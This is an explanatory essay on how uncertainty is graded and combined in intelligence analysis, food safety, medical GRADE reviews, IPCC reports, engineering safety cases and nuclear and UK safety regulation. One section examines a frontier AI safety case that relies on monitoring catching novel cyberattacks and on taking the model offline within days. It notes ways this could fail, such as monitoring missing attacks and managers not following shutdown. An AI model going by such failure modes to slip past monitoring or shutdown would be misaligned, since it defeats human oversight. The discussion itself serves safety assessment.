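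Suppose analysts think a foreign factory is probably making weapons. Their evidence might be a single defector's account, or it might be years of satellite images, intercepted orders and a visit by inspectors. The estimate could be 70% in both cases, but one new report could easily move the first estimate to 30% or 90% and would hardly change the second. An official who hears only the 70% can't tell whether it's worth waiting a month for more information. An official who hears only "low confidence" could easily conclude that the factory is probably not making weapons, which is not what the analysts think.

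In the public summary of the intelligence agencies' 2021 review of the origins of Covid-19, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council assessed "with low confidence" that the first human infection was "most likely" caused by contact with an infected animal. That sentence combined a confidence level with a likelihood, which the directive tells analysts to keep apart. Another agency judged, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory incident was the most likely cause. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favour a research-related origin, with low confidence. Most of these agencies thought their evidence was thin, whichever explanation they preferred.

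Directive 203 sets percentages for the likelihood words but gives no comparable rule for choosing between low, moderate and high confidence. Analysts are supposed to make up for this by explaining the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information or the nature of the subject. The directive also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, so analysts should not strengthen or soften a judgement to suit a policy. Policy-makers decide whether a 70% chance based on limited evidence justifies sanctions or a military strike.

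### Who says how much certainty food regulators need

EFSA assesses risks in the food chain for the European Commission and the EU's member states, which decide what to permit. Under its Scientific Committee's 2018 guidance on uncertainty, assessors list everything that could make their conclusion wrong, including poor data and doubtful models, and judge the combined effect. As far as they can, they express the result as a probability that the conclusion is true. If the evidence is too weak for a single figure, they can give a range, such as 60% to 95%. The probability is meant to reflect the weakness of the evidence, so assessors do not add a separate confidence level as the IPCC does.

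EFSA's verbal scale looks much like the other two, but the same words stand for different percentages.

| Term or nearest equivalent | IPCC | Directive 203 | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even | 33–66% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
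| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, almost no chance or almost impossible | 0–1% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The IPCC's probability bands overlap, so an outcome it calls "likely" may be almost certain. EFSA and Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysts, give each term a separate band. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC and EFSA scales.

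Under EFSA's guidance, decision-makers must say how much certainty they need. If assessors are 95% sure that a food additive keeps children's exposure below the safe level, that is enough for an official who requires 90% but not for one who requires 99%. To choose the required level, officials weigh the harm of approving an unsafe additive against the harm of banning a safe one. It is most useful to set this level before the assessment begins, because assessors then know when they can stop. If a rough calculation already gives 99% and officials need 90%, another year of work would add nothing to the decision.

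At Yucca Mountain, officials and legislators had never said what grade would be good enough, so people could easily settle on a standard once they knew the result.

EFSA's assessors often don't ask afresh in each case how much certainty is needed. Many assessments follow standard procedures with built-in safety margins, such as dividing the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people. Accepting the procedure means accepting in advance the degree of certainty it provides. The assessors then need to check whether the case has some unusual uncertainty that the standard margin doesn't cover. This saves a great deal of work, but someone reading a routine approval may never see that the factor of 100 contains the same kind of judgement that Weinberg found in a factor of ten.

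When assessors can't put a number on a doubt, they must describe it in words that don't imply a probability, and make clear that their stated probability depends on an assumption about it. Decision-makers have to choose for themselves what to do about such doubts.

### From certainty to recommendation in medicine

Medical researchers developed GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to judge treatments, tests and other interventions. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, uses it to summarise how far readers can rely on the results.

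Reviewers grade the evidence separately for each important outcome. A drug may have excellent evidence that it lowers blood pressure and hardly any on whether it prevents strokes, so a single grade for the drug would be misleading. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires the outcomes to include both desirable and undesirable effects. Reviewers then assign the evidence on each outcome one of four levels of certainty.

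| Certainty | How close the true effect probably is to the estimate |
|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are very confident that it lies close |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly substantially different |
| Low | Possibly substantially different |
| Very low | Probably substantially different |

The starting level depends on the study's design. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's medical research council, starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low. Chance decides who gets the treatment in a randomised trial, so the groups should be alike in other respects, whereas people who took a drug in an observational study may have been healthier or richer to begin with.

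Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the grade:

- *Risk of bias:* the studies have flaws in design or conduct, such as many patients dropping out.
- *Inconsistency:* the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness:* the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- *Imprecision:* there are too few patients or events to pin down the effect, as with a safety claim based on thirty clean tests.
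- *Publication bias:* studies with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished.

Reviewers can lower a grade by one or two levels for each weakness in the evidence. Trials with serious flaws and few patients might drop from high to low, the level where observational evidence starts. Reviewers can also raise a grade, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if larger doses produce larger effects, or if the remaining biases would probably have hidden the effect rather than created it. One example of a very large effect is that of insulin in a diabetic emergency that used to kill nearly everyone. No plausible difference between the patients could account for so many recoveries.

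A Cochrane review normally rates the certainty of the evidence without making a recommendation. A guideline panel, which often includes doctors and patients, then uses the evidence to recommend for or against the treatment, and grades that recommendation separately. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Panels consider the certainty of the evidence, but also what patients value and, for some decisions, cost and feasibility. High certainty can therefore lead to a conditional recommendation. For example, if good trials show that a drug adds two months of life but causes severe nausea, a panel might recommend it conditionally because some patients will want it and others won't.

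The opposite combination, a strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence, needs more justification. GRADE's guidance accepts it in five situations. The first is an emergency. If a patient on a blood-thinning drug is bleeding into the brain, doctors should reverse the drug's effect even without good trials. Second, when a treatment's benefit is uncertain but its harm or cost is well established, a panel can strongly recommend against it. Third, when weak evidence suggests that two treatments are equally good, a panel may firmly prefer the safer or cheaper one. Fourth, when good evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, weak evidence that one is more dangerous can be enough to advise against it. Fifth, even weak evidence of a disastrous harm may justify avoiding a treatment.

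In all five cases, the panel can be fairly sure what to do without being sure how large the effect is. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the consequences if the evidence is wrong, and GRADE accounts for this in the recommendation instead of inflating the certainty grade. But guideline panels take over part of the judgement about acceptable uncertainty. A strong recommendation means that nearly all patients should get the treatment, so it leaves a doctor with much less to decide than a government has when it receives an IPCC confidence level.

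### Carbon prices on both scales

The same evidence can receive quite different ratings under GRADE and the IPCC's scheme. In a thesis on climate-policy evidence, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt pooled studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes, which charge emitters for the greenhouse gases they release. At least 17 had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. The published version of the analysis put the range at 4% to 15% after correcting for publication bias. The thesis also identified nine mechanisms by which a carbon price lowers emissions.

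Suppose reviewers use GRADE to rate the evidence that carbon prices reduce emissions. No one randomly assigned carbon prices to governments, so the evidence is observational and starts at low. A government that adopts a carbon price may adopt other climate policies at the same time, and reviewers who thought the studies had not allowed for this would lower the grade to very low. The spread of results matters little for a claim about direction. Correcting for publication bias shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. A reduction of 5% to 21% is too small to raise the grade, and reviewers could raise it for a dose-response relation only if higher prices clearly went with deeper cuts. A final grade of low would be reasonable.

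An IPCC team would start by considering all the evidence relevant to the claim. Many schemes have been studied, most results agree, and economic theory and the identified mechanisms explain why. The team could reasonably call the evidence medium or robust and the agreement high, which would support medium or high confidence. In its 2022 report on reducing emissions, published before this meta-analysis, the IPCC stated with high confidence that economic instruments, a category that includes carbon prices, had been effective in reducing emissions.

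One organisation could therefore report low certainty and another high confidence without disagreeing about a single study. GRADE makes the lack of randomisation visible and requires reviewers to justify every step up or down. But it gives evidence on a national tax a lower starting rating because nobody can run a randomised trial of one, and knowing how the tax works counts for little directly. The IPCC's scheme does count that knowledge, but a reader who sees only "high confidence" can't tell how much the authors lowered their rating for the lack of randomised comparisons. Agreement between studies can also be misleading if most of them share the same flaw.

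Both results depend on the exact claim. If the claim were that a carbon price cuts emissions by at least 10%, the spread from 5% to 21% would matter a great deal, and an IPCC team might have to lower its confidence from high to medium or low. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) devote much of *Core GRADE 2* to choosing which claim to grade, because reviewers may be sure that an effect exists but unsure that it is large enough to matter. A finance minister deciding on a tax would probably need a grade for the claim that the effect is large enough.

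### Whether trained raters agree

A grade is of little use to a decision-maker if it depends mainly on who gave it. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that nobody can apply GRADE mechanically, and that two people might reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Researchers have measured how often this happens.

A common measure of agreement between raters is *kappa*, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In an early test of GRADE, kappa was 0.40. If two raters used all four levels equally often, they would match by chance a quarter of the time, so a kappa of 0.40 would mean that they chose the same level in about 55% of cases.

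More detailed instructions and training improved reliability. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), research students and members of the GRADE Working Group did two training exercises and then assessed the evidence for 16 outcomes. They first recorded an overall impression, then applied GRADE's criteria. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the first impressions was 0.31 for the students and 0.27 for the Working Group members. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 and 0.72.

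The comparison is useful because the same people judged the same evidence both times. The experts' unaided judgments were no more consistent than the students', so experience alone did not produce agreement. However, several of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE, and the raters had just trained on it. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues tested it in more ordinary conditions in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*. Two experienced reviewers graded the evidence in two systematic reviews, one of 48 studies and the other of 125. Their agreement on the quality of the evidence ranged from poor to moderate.

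A single grade from a single rater is therefore fairly unreliable, and a difference of one level between two organisations may not reflect a real difference in the evidence. Raters who have taken the same course can also agree because they make the same mistake, and a rule that always gave observational studies a low grade would produce perfect agreement even where the grade was wrong. The reasons for a grade matter partly because a reader can check them without trusting the rater.

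### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

GRADE's recent revision dealt mainly with its instructions. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) complain that two decades of separate papers had left users with outdated and badly organised guidance. They and others set out a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven articles in the medical journal BMJ between April and June 2025. Core GRADE still separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation. A new GRADE Book has also been replacing the GRADE Working Group's older *GRADE Handbook* chapter by chapter since 2024, so two guideline panels that both claim to follow GRADE may be using different versions of the instructions.

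The IPCC had not replaced its 2010 note by early 2026, but some of its authors wanted to make confidence levels easier to trace. In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx proposed borrowing GRADE's structured questions and summaries while keeping the IPCC's own terms. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, developed the idea in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They find that the current framework often produces confidence statements that rest on expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat. For studies of how past policies worked, they want authors to start from systematic reviews if these exist, and they suggest intermediate steps if none are available.

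Skea and colleagues took up the proposal in their material for the IPCC's February 2026 workshop and called GRADE complementary to the existing guidance. The IPCC has not endorsed their material. Skea and colleagues also argue that AI systems should not assign confidence or likelihood ratings, citing research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident and specialised ones struggled to reproduce the reasoning behind IPCC confidence levels. AI tools might still help authors find and sort studies. This is becoming urgent because, according to Skea and colleagues, about as many new climate studies now appear each year as the IPCC assessed in its first four rounds of reports combined.

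## Putting numbers on confidence in a safety argument

GRADE and the IPCC's scales rate one finding at a time. A safety case combines many findings into a single argument, and anyone acting on it will want to know how far to trust the conclusion when every part is somewhat uncertain. Engineers have proposed at least a dozen ways to calculate this confidence as a probability. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but the result depends heavily on how the author lays out the argument.

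### How a safety case divides a claim

Safety case writers divide a broad claim into narrower *subclaims* until each one is narrow enough to check against evidence. A step may also need a *side-claim*, which states the conditions under which the subclaims establish the claim above them.

Barrett and colleagues worked through an example in their 2025 study, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They started from a published template for arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to help people carry out harmful cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One branch deals with kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. Developers can't test a model for those in advance, so the branch relies on noticing such an attack and withdrawing the model in time. In the study's expanded version, the developer claims that this would take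 at most seven days, and supports the claim with three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The side-claim is that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Without it, the developer could meet all three deadlines and still take a month. Each subclaim also rests on a piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. For the last subclaim, the evidence is a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. The fragment therefore has seven parts that could be wrong: three links from evidence to subclaim, three side-claims about the evidence, and the side-claim about timing.

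A *defeater* is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it proved true. The study gives two for this fragment: some new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers under pressure to keep the service running might not follow the shutdown procedure.

### Checking the argument before assigning probabilities

Barrett and colleagues used a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby had set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its users first make a yes-or-no judgement about whether the argument is sound. They check that the subclaims and side-claim would together guarantee the claim above them, and that the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true.

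A claim can be highly probable even when the evidence for it is weak, because it may have seemed probable before anyone collected the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore want reviewers to consider how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure is the logarithm of P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where the ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a working shutdown procedure would pass a drill 95% of the time, but a faulty one would pass 90% of the time because the staff had rehearsed. The ratio is only about 1.06, so a successful drill should barely increase confidence that the procedure works.

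Reviewers and developers also search for defeaters. They may refute a defeater, or change the system or the argument to deal with it. Otherwise they must record it as a residual doubt and show that the risk it poses is acceptably small. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a justification so thorough that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Reviewers and developers therefore make some of the judgements about acceptable uncertainty during the assessment, before anyone has calculated an overall probability.

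### Two rules for combining doubts

Suppose a claim depends on two parts, A and B, both being true. The probability that both are true is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. If A and B are independent, this is P(A) × P(B). The *product rule* extends this to any number of parts by multiplying the confidence in each.

The *sum-of-doubts rule* starts from the ways the argument could fail. At least one part must be false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities that each part is false. If the doubts are d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, then:

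confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

With two independent parts, each held with 90% confidence, the product rule gives 81% and the sum of doubts gives 80%. The difference of one percentage point is the chance that both parts are false, which the sum counts twice. The rules give almost the same answer when there are few parts and the doubts are small.

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but only the product rule needs it. The sum-of-doubts bound holds however the parts are related. If the same careful team did all the work, the parts will tend to be right or wrong together, and the probability that all are right will be higher than the product. If the parts tend to fail in different circumstances, that probability may be lower than the product.

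### The seven-part calculation

The study assigned made-up confidence levels to the fragment to show how the rules work.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Updated safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The side-claim about timing also received 0.8. Multiplying all seven numbers gives about 0.17, which rounds to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule gives −0.5, which the study rounds up to 0. A lower bound of zero provides no assurance that the seven-day claim is true, but it doesn't mean the claim is certainly false.

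Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each part would need for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven parts are equally strong, the sum of doubts allows each a doubt of 0.05/7, or about 0.7%, while the product rule requires confidence in each to be the seventh root of 0.95. Both methods give about 99.3% confidence per part. The complete safety case would have many more parts, so each would need even higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues considered such levels extremely difficult to reach, since experts would be judging what unknown attackers and managers under pressure might do. Whether even 95% would be enough is a separate decision.

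To estimate the individual probabilities, the study tried a version of the Delphi method with language models as the experts. In this method, panelists make estimates and revise them after considering each other's reasoning. An outside reviewer can repeat the process more easily with models than with people. However, models trained on similar material may agree because they share the same mistakes, as GRADE raters from the same course can.

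The calculation is more useful for comparisons. If refuting the doubt about undetected attacks raised the first figure in the table from 0.6 to 0.85, overall confidence would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the doubt about managers might raise overall confidence only to 0.20. If the two investigations require similar resources, the team should probably start with detection, even if nobody believes that overall confidence is exactly 0.17.

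### Why thorough arguments get low scores

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report shows how quickly confidence can fall as an argument gains levels. In their example, every claim rests on four parts, and confidence in each item at the bottom is 99%. Under the product rule, confidence is 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, 52% at the third and 7% at the fourth, where the claim depends on 256 bottom items. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, confidence at the fourth level is zero.

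Some of this fall is justified, because an argument that needs 256 things to be true is vulnerable. But authors also choose how many of their assumptions to write down. If one developer lists a questionable assumption and another leaves it out, the second will get a higher score for an equally doubtful system.

A later recalculation of the cyber example shows how easily this can happen. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give 21.8% as the product for the same fragment. They multiplied the results for the three subclaims but left out the 0.8 for the side-claim about timing. Including it reduces the product to 17.4%.

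Analysts using the 2022 method can adjust the result by hand, for example to give credit for several small, well-justified steps instead of one large leap. Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

### Different rules for different arguments

By December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. In their 2025 report, they choose the calculation according to why a claim has several subclaims. For example, two tests may address the same concern or different ones. The table applies five of the report's calculations to three subclaims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%.

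| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of doubts | 55% |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidence levels | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| They overlap so much that the weaker two add nothing | Highest confidence level | 90% |
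| Each addresses all the concerns independently | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three inputs give answers from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Choosing the wrong rule can therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging a subclaim by a few percentage points.

The last rule suits evidence from different methods. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and analysis of the code gives 90%. If the methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the confidence that the methods are different enough. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems wrong, because doubt about whether the second method adds anything shouldn't reduce confidence in the first.

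Averaging can also overstate confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system can withstand each of two equally important hazards. The average, 90%, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will survive whichever hazard occurs. But the probability that it can withstand both is only 81%, if the two judgements are independent.

The cyber fragment doesn't fit the last three rows of the table, because each step relies on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the probability of timely detection, then of a timely update given detection, then of timely removal given both. They argue that the original subclaims already have this conditional form, so the product is exact. It is exact for the probability that all three steps meet their deadlines, if whoever supplied the figures meant them as conditional probabilities. But the seven-day claim could still hold if one step was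 late, because, as Barrett and colleagues recognise, a quick update could make up for slow detection. The product may therefore understate confidence in the seven-day claim.

For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram with probability tables showing how each part depends on others. In their example, testers judge a program against reference answers that may be wrong, and an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing. If the testers first make sure the specification is easy to test, that chance falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the probabilities "from the air", and value the exercise mainly for what it shows about how the parts are related.

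### How confidence limits the risk anyone can claim

A safety claim can contain a probability, such as "the system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses". Confidence in the claim is then a second probability, and a decision-maker needs a way to combine the two.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, supplied one by considering the worst case. Suppose experts believe that the failure rate is at most y, with doubt x. There is a probability of 1 − x that they are right, in which case the chance of failure on the next use is at most y. There is a probability of x that they are wrong, and the worst possibility is then that the system is certain to fail. The overall chance of failure is therefore at most:

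(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose a regulator will accept a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The developer can't meet this by claiming 1 in 1,000, because any doubt about the claim raises the bound above the limit. A claim of 1 in 10,000 leaves room for some doubt. If x is the probability that this claim is wrong, setting x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x equal to 0.001 gives x = 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.09%, so the developer needs about 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim.

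Strengthening the claim further hardly helps. Even a claim that the system never fails would need 99.9% confidence. If confidence is only 95%, the bound can't fall below 5%, or 1 in 20, however low a failure rate the developer claims.

The bound is so demanding because it assumes that disaster is certain if the claim is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report describes a more general version, which replaces the 1 with an estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong. Suppose assessors have good reason to think that the failure rate in that case would be no worse than 1 in 100. With 95% confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is at most 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, which is within the regulator's limit. A developer might therefore gain more by reducing the risk if the argument is wrong than by trying to raise confidence from 95% to 99.91%. But the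 reason for believing the 1 in 100 figure must not depend on the argument that is assumed to be wrong.

In slides applying the 2011 mathematics, Strigini (2023) shows that the worst-case risk falls as a system continues to operate safely. If engineers are 90% sure that a system never fails, the worst-case chance of failure on its first use is 10%. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the worst case for the next use is about 1 in 25,000, because a very unreliable system would almost certainly have failed by then. This calculation requires the uses to be independent and the conditions to stay the same, which is hard to satisfy for an AI model whose users keep finding new things to do with it. Somebody also had to accept up to a 10% chance of failure during those first 1,000 uses.

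There is good reason not to assume the doubt is tiny. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be. Both had been through the thorough and expensive checks that highly critical systems require.

### Graydon and Holloway's objections

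In a 2016 report for NASA, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Most used Bayesian belief networks or mathematical theories of evidence that distinguish disbelief from ignorance. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

In one of their examples, a system was supposed to be safe because its designers had dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In other examples, a claim had many well-supported subclaims and one very weak one, and the calculated confidence in the claim barely reflected the weak one. Averaging has the same effect, since 19 subclaims at 99% and one at 5% still average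 94%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject both arguments before any calculation, since nobody could judge such weak subclaims to be true. Even if someone did the calculation for the hazard list, multiplying by the side-claim's probability would reduce the result from 89.9% to 0.009%. This reply is a good answer to the extreme cases, but it is less helpful with a subclaim that only just passes as true, because the result then depends on where reviewers set the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby hope the probabilities will draw attention to such subclaims.

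Graydon and Holloway also showed that the way an author divides an argument can change the score. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, and argue that ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. A simpler remedy is to give the ten subclaims together the same weight as the one they replaced, which keeps the average at 72.5% but requires assessors to justify the weights.

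These replies don't answer Graydon and Holloway's more basic complaint that people who proposed numerical methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical records. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report improves the logic, but it also relies on worked examples and doesn't show that systems given 99% confidence turn out to be safe more often than those given 90%.

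Most engineers who prepare safety cases are also unconvinced by numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Thirteen viewed these methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the varied evidence in a safety case to single numbers. The supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities.

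In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) try to address some of these concerns with a language in which reviewers describe their confidence in words. The words correspond to *fuzzy sets*, categories with gradual boundaries, so a claim can partly belong to "high confidence". Reviewers can also inspect the rules for combining the parts. But people can interpret the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that differing interpretations of "fair chance" before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba contributed to its failure.

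### Arguments that begin after the system is built

The calculations start from the written argument. In their 2026 critique of AI safety cases, Feakins and colleagues question how developers arrive at that argument. For example, they object that the same cyber template's claim of "no risk" from new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Barrett and colleagues' version fills in some of the missing reasoning, but its details are hypothetical.

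Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that researchers on AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. The resulting argument tends to be that a model is safe because its developer tested it and couldn't find a serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many. An AI developer that began its safety case during development might change how it trains a model so that the model learns less about chemical or biological weapons. Feakins and colleagues still see a place for the tests AI researchers have devised.

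Bloomfield and Rushby had warned of a related problem in 2022. Anyone building a safety case for a finished system has to discover reasons why it should be safe, which may be impossible for machine learning, they wrote, because these systems lack the structure and design that could provide those reasons. If so, more testing at release may not raise confidence in the parts of an AI safety case to anywhere near 99.3%.

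Barrett and colleagues ran into another difficulty that starting earlier might not solve. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from each residual doubt, including doubt about whether monitoring will catch a new kind of attack in time. For that doubt, experts would have to estimate the likelihood and harm of an attack when nobody yet knows what it looks like. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that the safety argument depends less on predicting the attack. The developer would then have to show that the system and its surroundings could withstand attacks that the monitoring missed.

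## Deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable

Lawmakers seldom tell a regulator how much risk or doubt to accept. Baram's *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law* found that most American statutes specify what procedure agencies should follow and what they should consider, but few give complete guidance on how strict to be. Agencies decide the rest and courts review their decisions, so two agencies can set different limits for the same chemical.

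### Reasonable assurance

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations express this standard as "reasonable assurance" that a reactor will not endanger the public. Courts treat the two phrases as interchangeable, according to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), an article in a Columbia University law journal.

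Neither phrase has a numerical definition. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (1975), opponents of nuclear power argued that regulators had not done enough about accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. The regulators replied that they did not claim absolute "assurance", even for an accident they had studied at great length, and the court sided with them.

A company must show that its reactor meets the regulations. Once it does, the law presumes reasonable assurance, and most of the burden passes to any objector, who must show that something about the particular plant makes the general rules inadequate. Dangers beyond current data or technology don't count for much. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975) reports that a court upheld the Maine Yankee plant's licence and held that the evidence could be sufficient without going beyond present technology.

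Regulators could also license a reactor while they were still working on a known safety problem. In the late 1970s the NRC reviewed more than a hundred problems common to many reactors and classed 17 as "unresolved safety issues". To approve a plant affected by one, the staff had to describe the problem, explain how they planned to solve it and give a rational basis for going ahead. They might expect a solution before the plant opened, or think that the problem wouldn't matter until the plant had run for years. If nobody had raised the issue at the hearing, an appeal board asked only whether the staff's treatment was "at least plausible".

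The Columbia article is a critic's account, written soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and some of the reasons it lists for going ahead are sensible. For example, a study meant to confirm a rule that already seems adequate needn't delay a licence. But the article also quotes a 1977 letter in which the chairman of the NRC's safety advisers admitted that some "resolved" items were resolved only administratively and that their technical evaluation was unfinished. A reader could easily take "resolved" to mean that engineers had removed a doubt when officials had only agreed to accept it.

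### Reasonable expectation at Yucca Mountain

Inspectors can monitor a reactor for as long as it runs, but no one can count on them being at a waste repository in 10,000 years, so the Environmental Protection Agency chose a different phrase for Yucca Mountain. Under its rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, there is a "reasonable expectation" of compliance if the NRC is satisfied, on the full record, that the repository will comply. This standard requires "less than absolute proof" because absolute proof is impossible over such long periods. The NRC's *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation* adds a matching definition to the licensing rules.

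To get a licence, the Department of Energy "must demonstrate" compliance even for the years when workers would still be handling waste at the surface, according to the regulations reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Public health and environmental radiation protection standards for Yucca Mountain Nevada*.

The application can succeed despite missing data, but the department can't leave an important parameter out of its analysis because it is hard to quantify. With almost no corrosion data above 120 °C, for example, it would need a range of corrosion rates wide enough to reflect how little is known. Under the definition, analysts must also consider the full range of reasonable values instead of only the extremes, so worst-case assumptions alone don't satisfy it. The NRC's staff applied this test to reach their favourable finding on safety after closure, published in October 2014.

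### British limits and the duty to do more

Britain combines numerical limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act in many workplaces, published the limits it uses as a guide. It generally considers a yearly risk of death intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public when someone else imposes the risk. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for either group. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

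The courts explained that duty in a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may stop reducing the risk only when these are grossly disproportionate to it.

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 2,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year, which is within the tolerable range. A new barrier would remove three-quarters of the risk, preventing 0.03 deaths a year, or 0.9 over 30 years. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the barrier is worth £1.8 million. The company must install the barrier if it costs £1 million, and probably if it costs £3 million, since that is less than twice the benefit. It could refuse if the barrier cost £50 million. There is no fixed limit on the ratio of cost to benefit, but the Executive suggested some figures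 to the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s. It said costs might reasonably reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, and between two and ten times for risks to the public, depending on the size of the risk.

Although the limits are only guidance, the duty is legally binding, and an employer who is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Executive also expects more cautious assumptions when the evidence is poor, especially if the harm could be severe or irreversible. Missing evidence therefore tends to count against the employer, whereas in American reactor hearings it has often counted against the objector.

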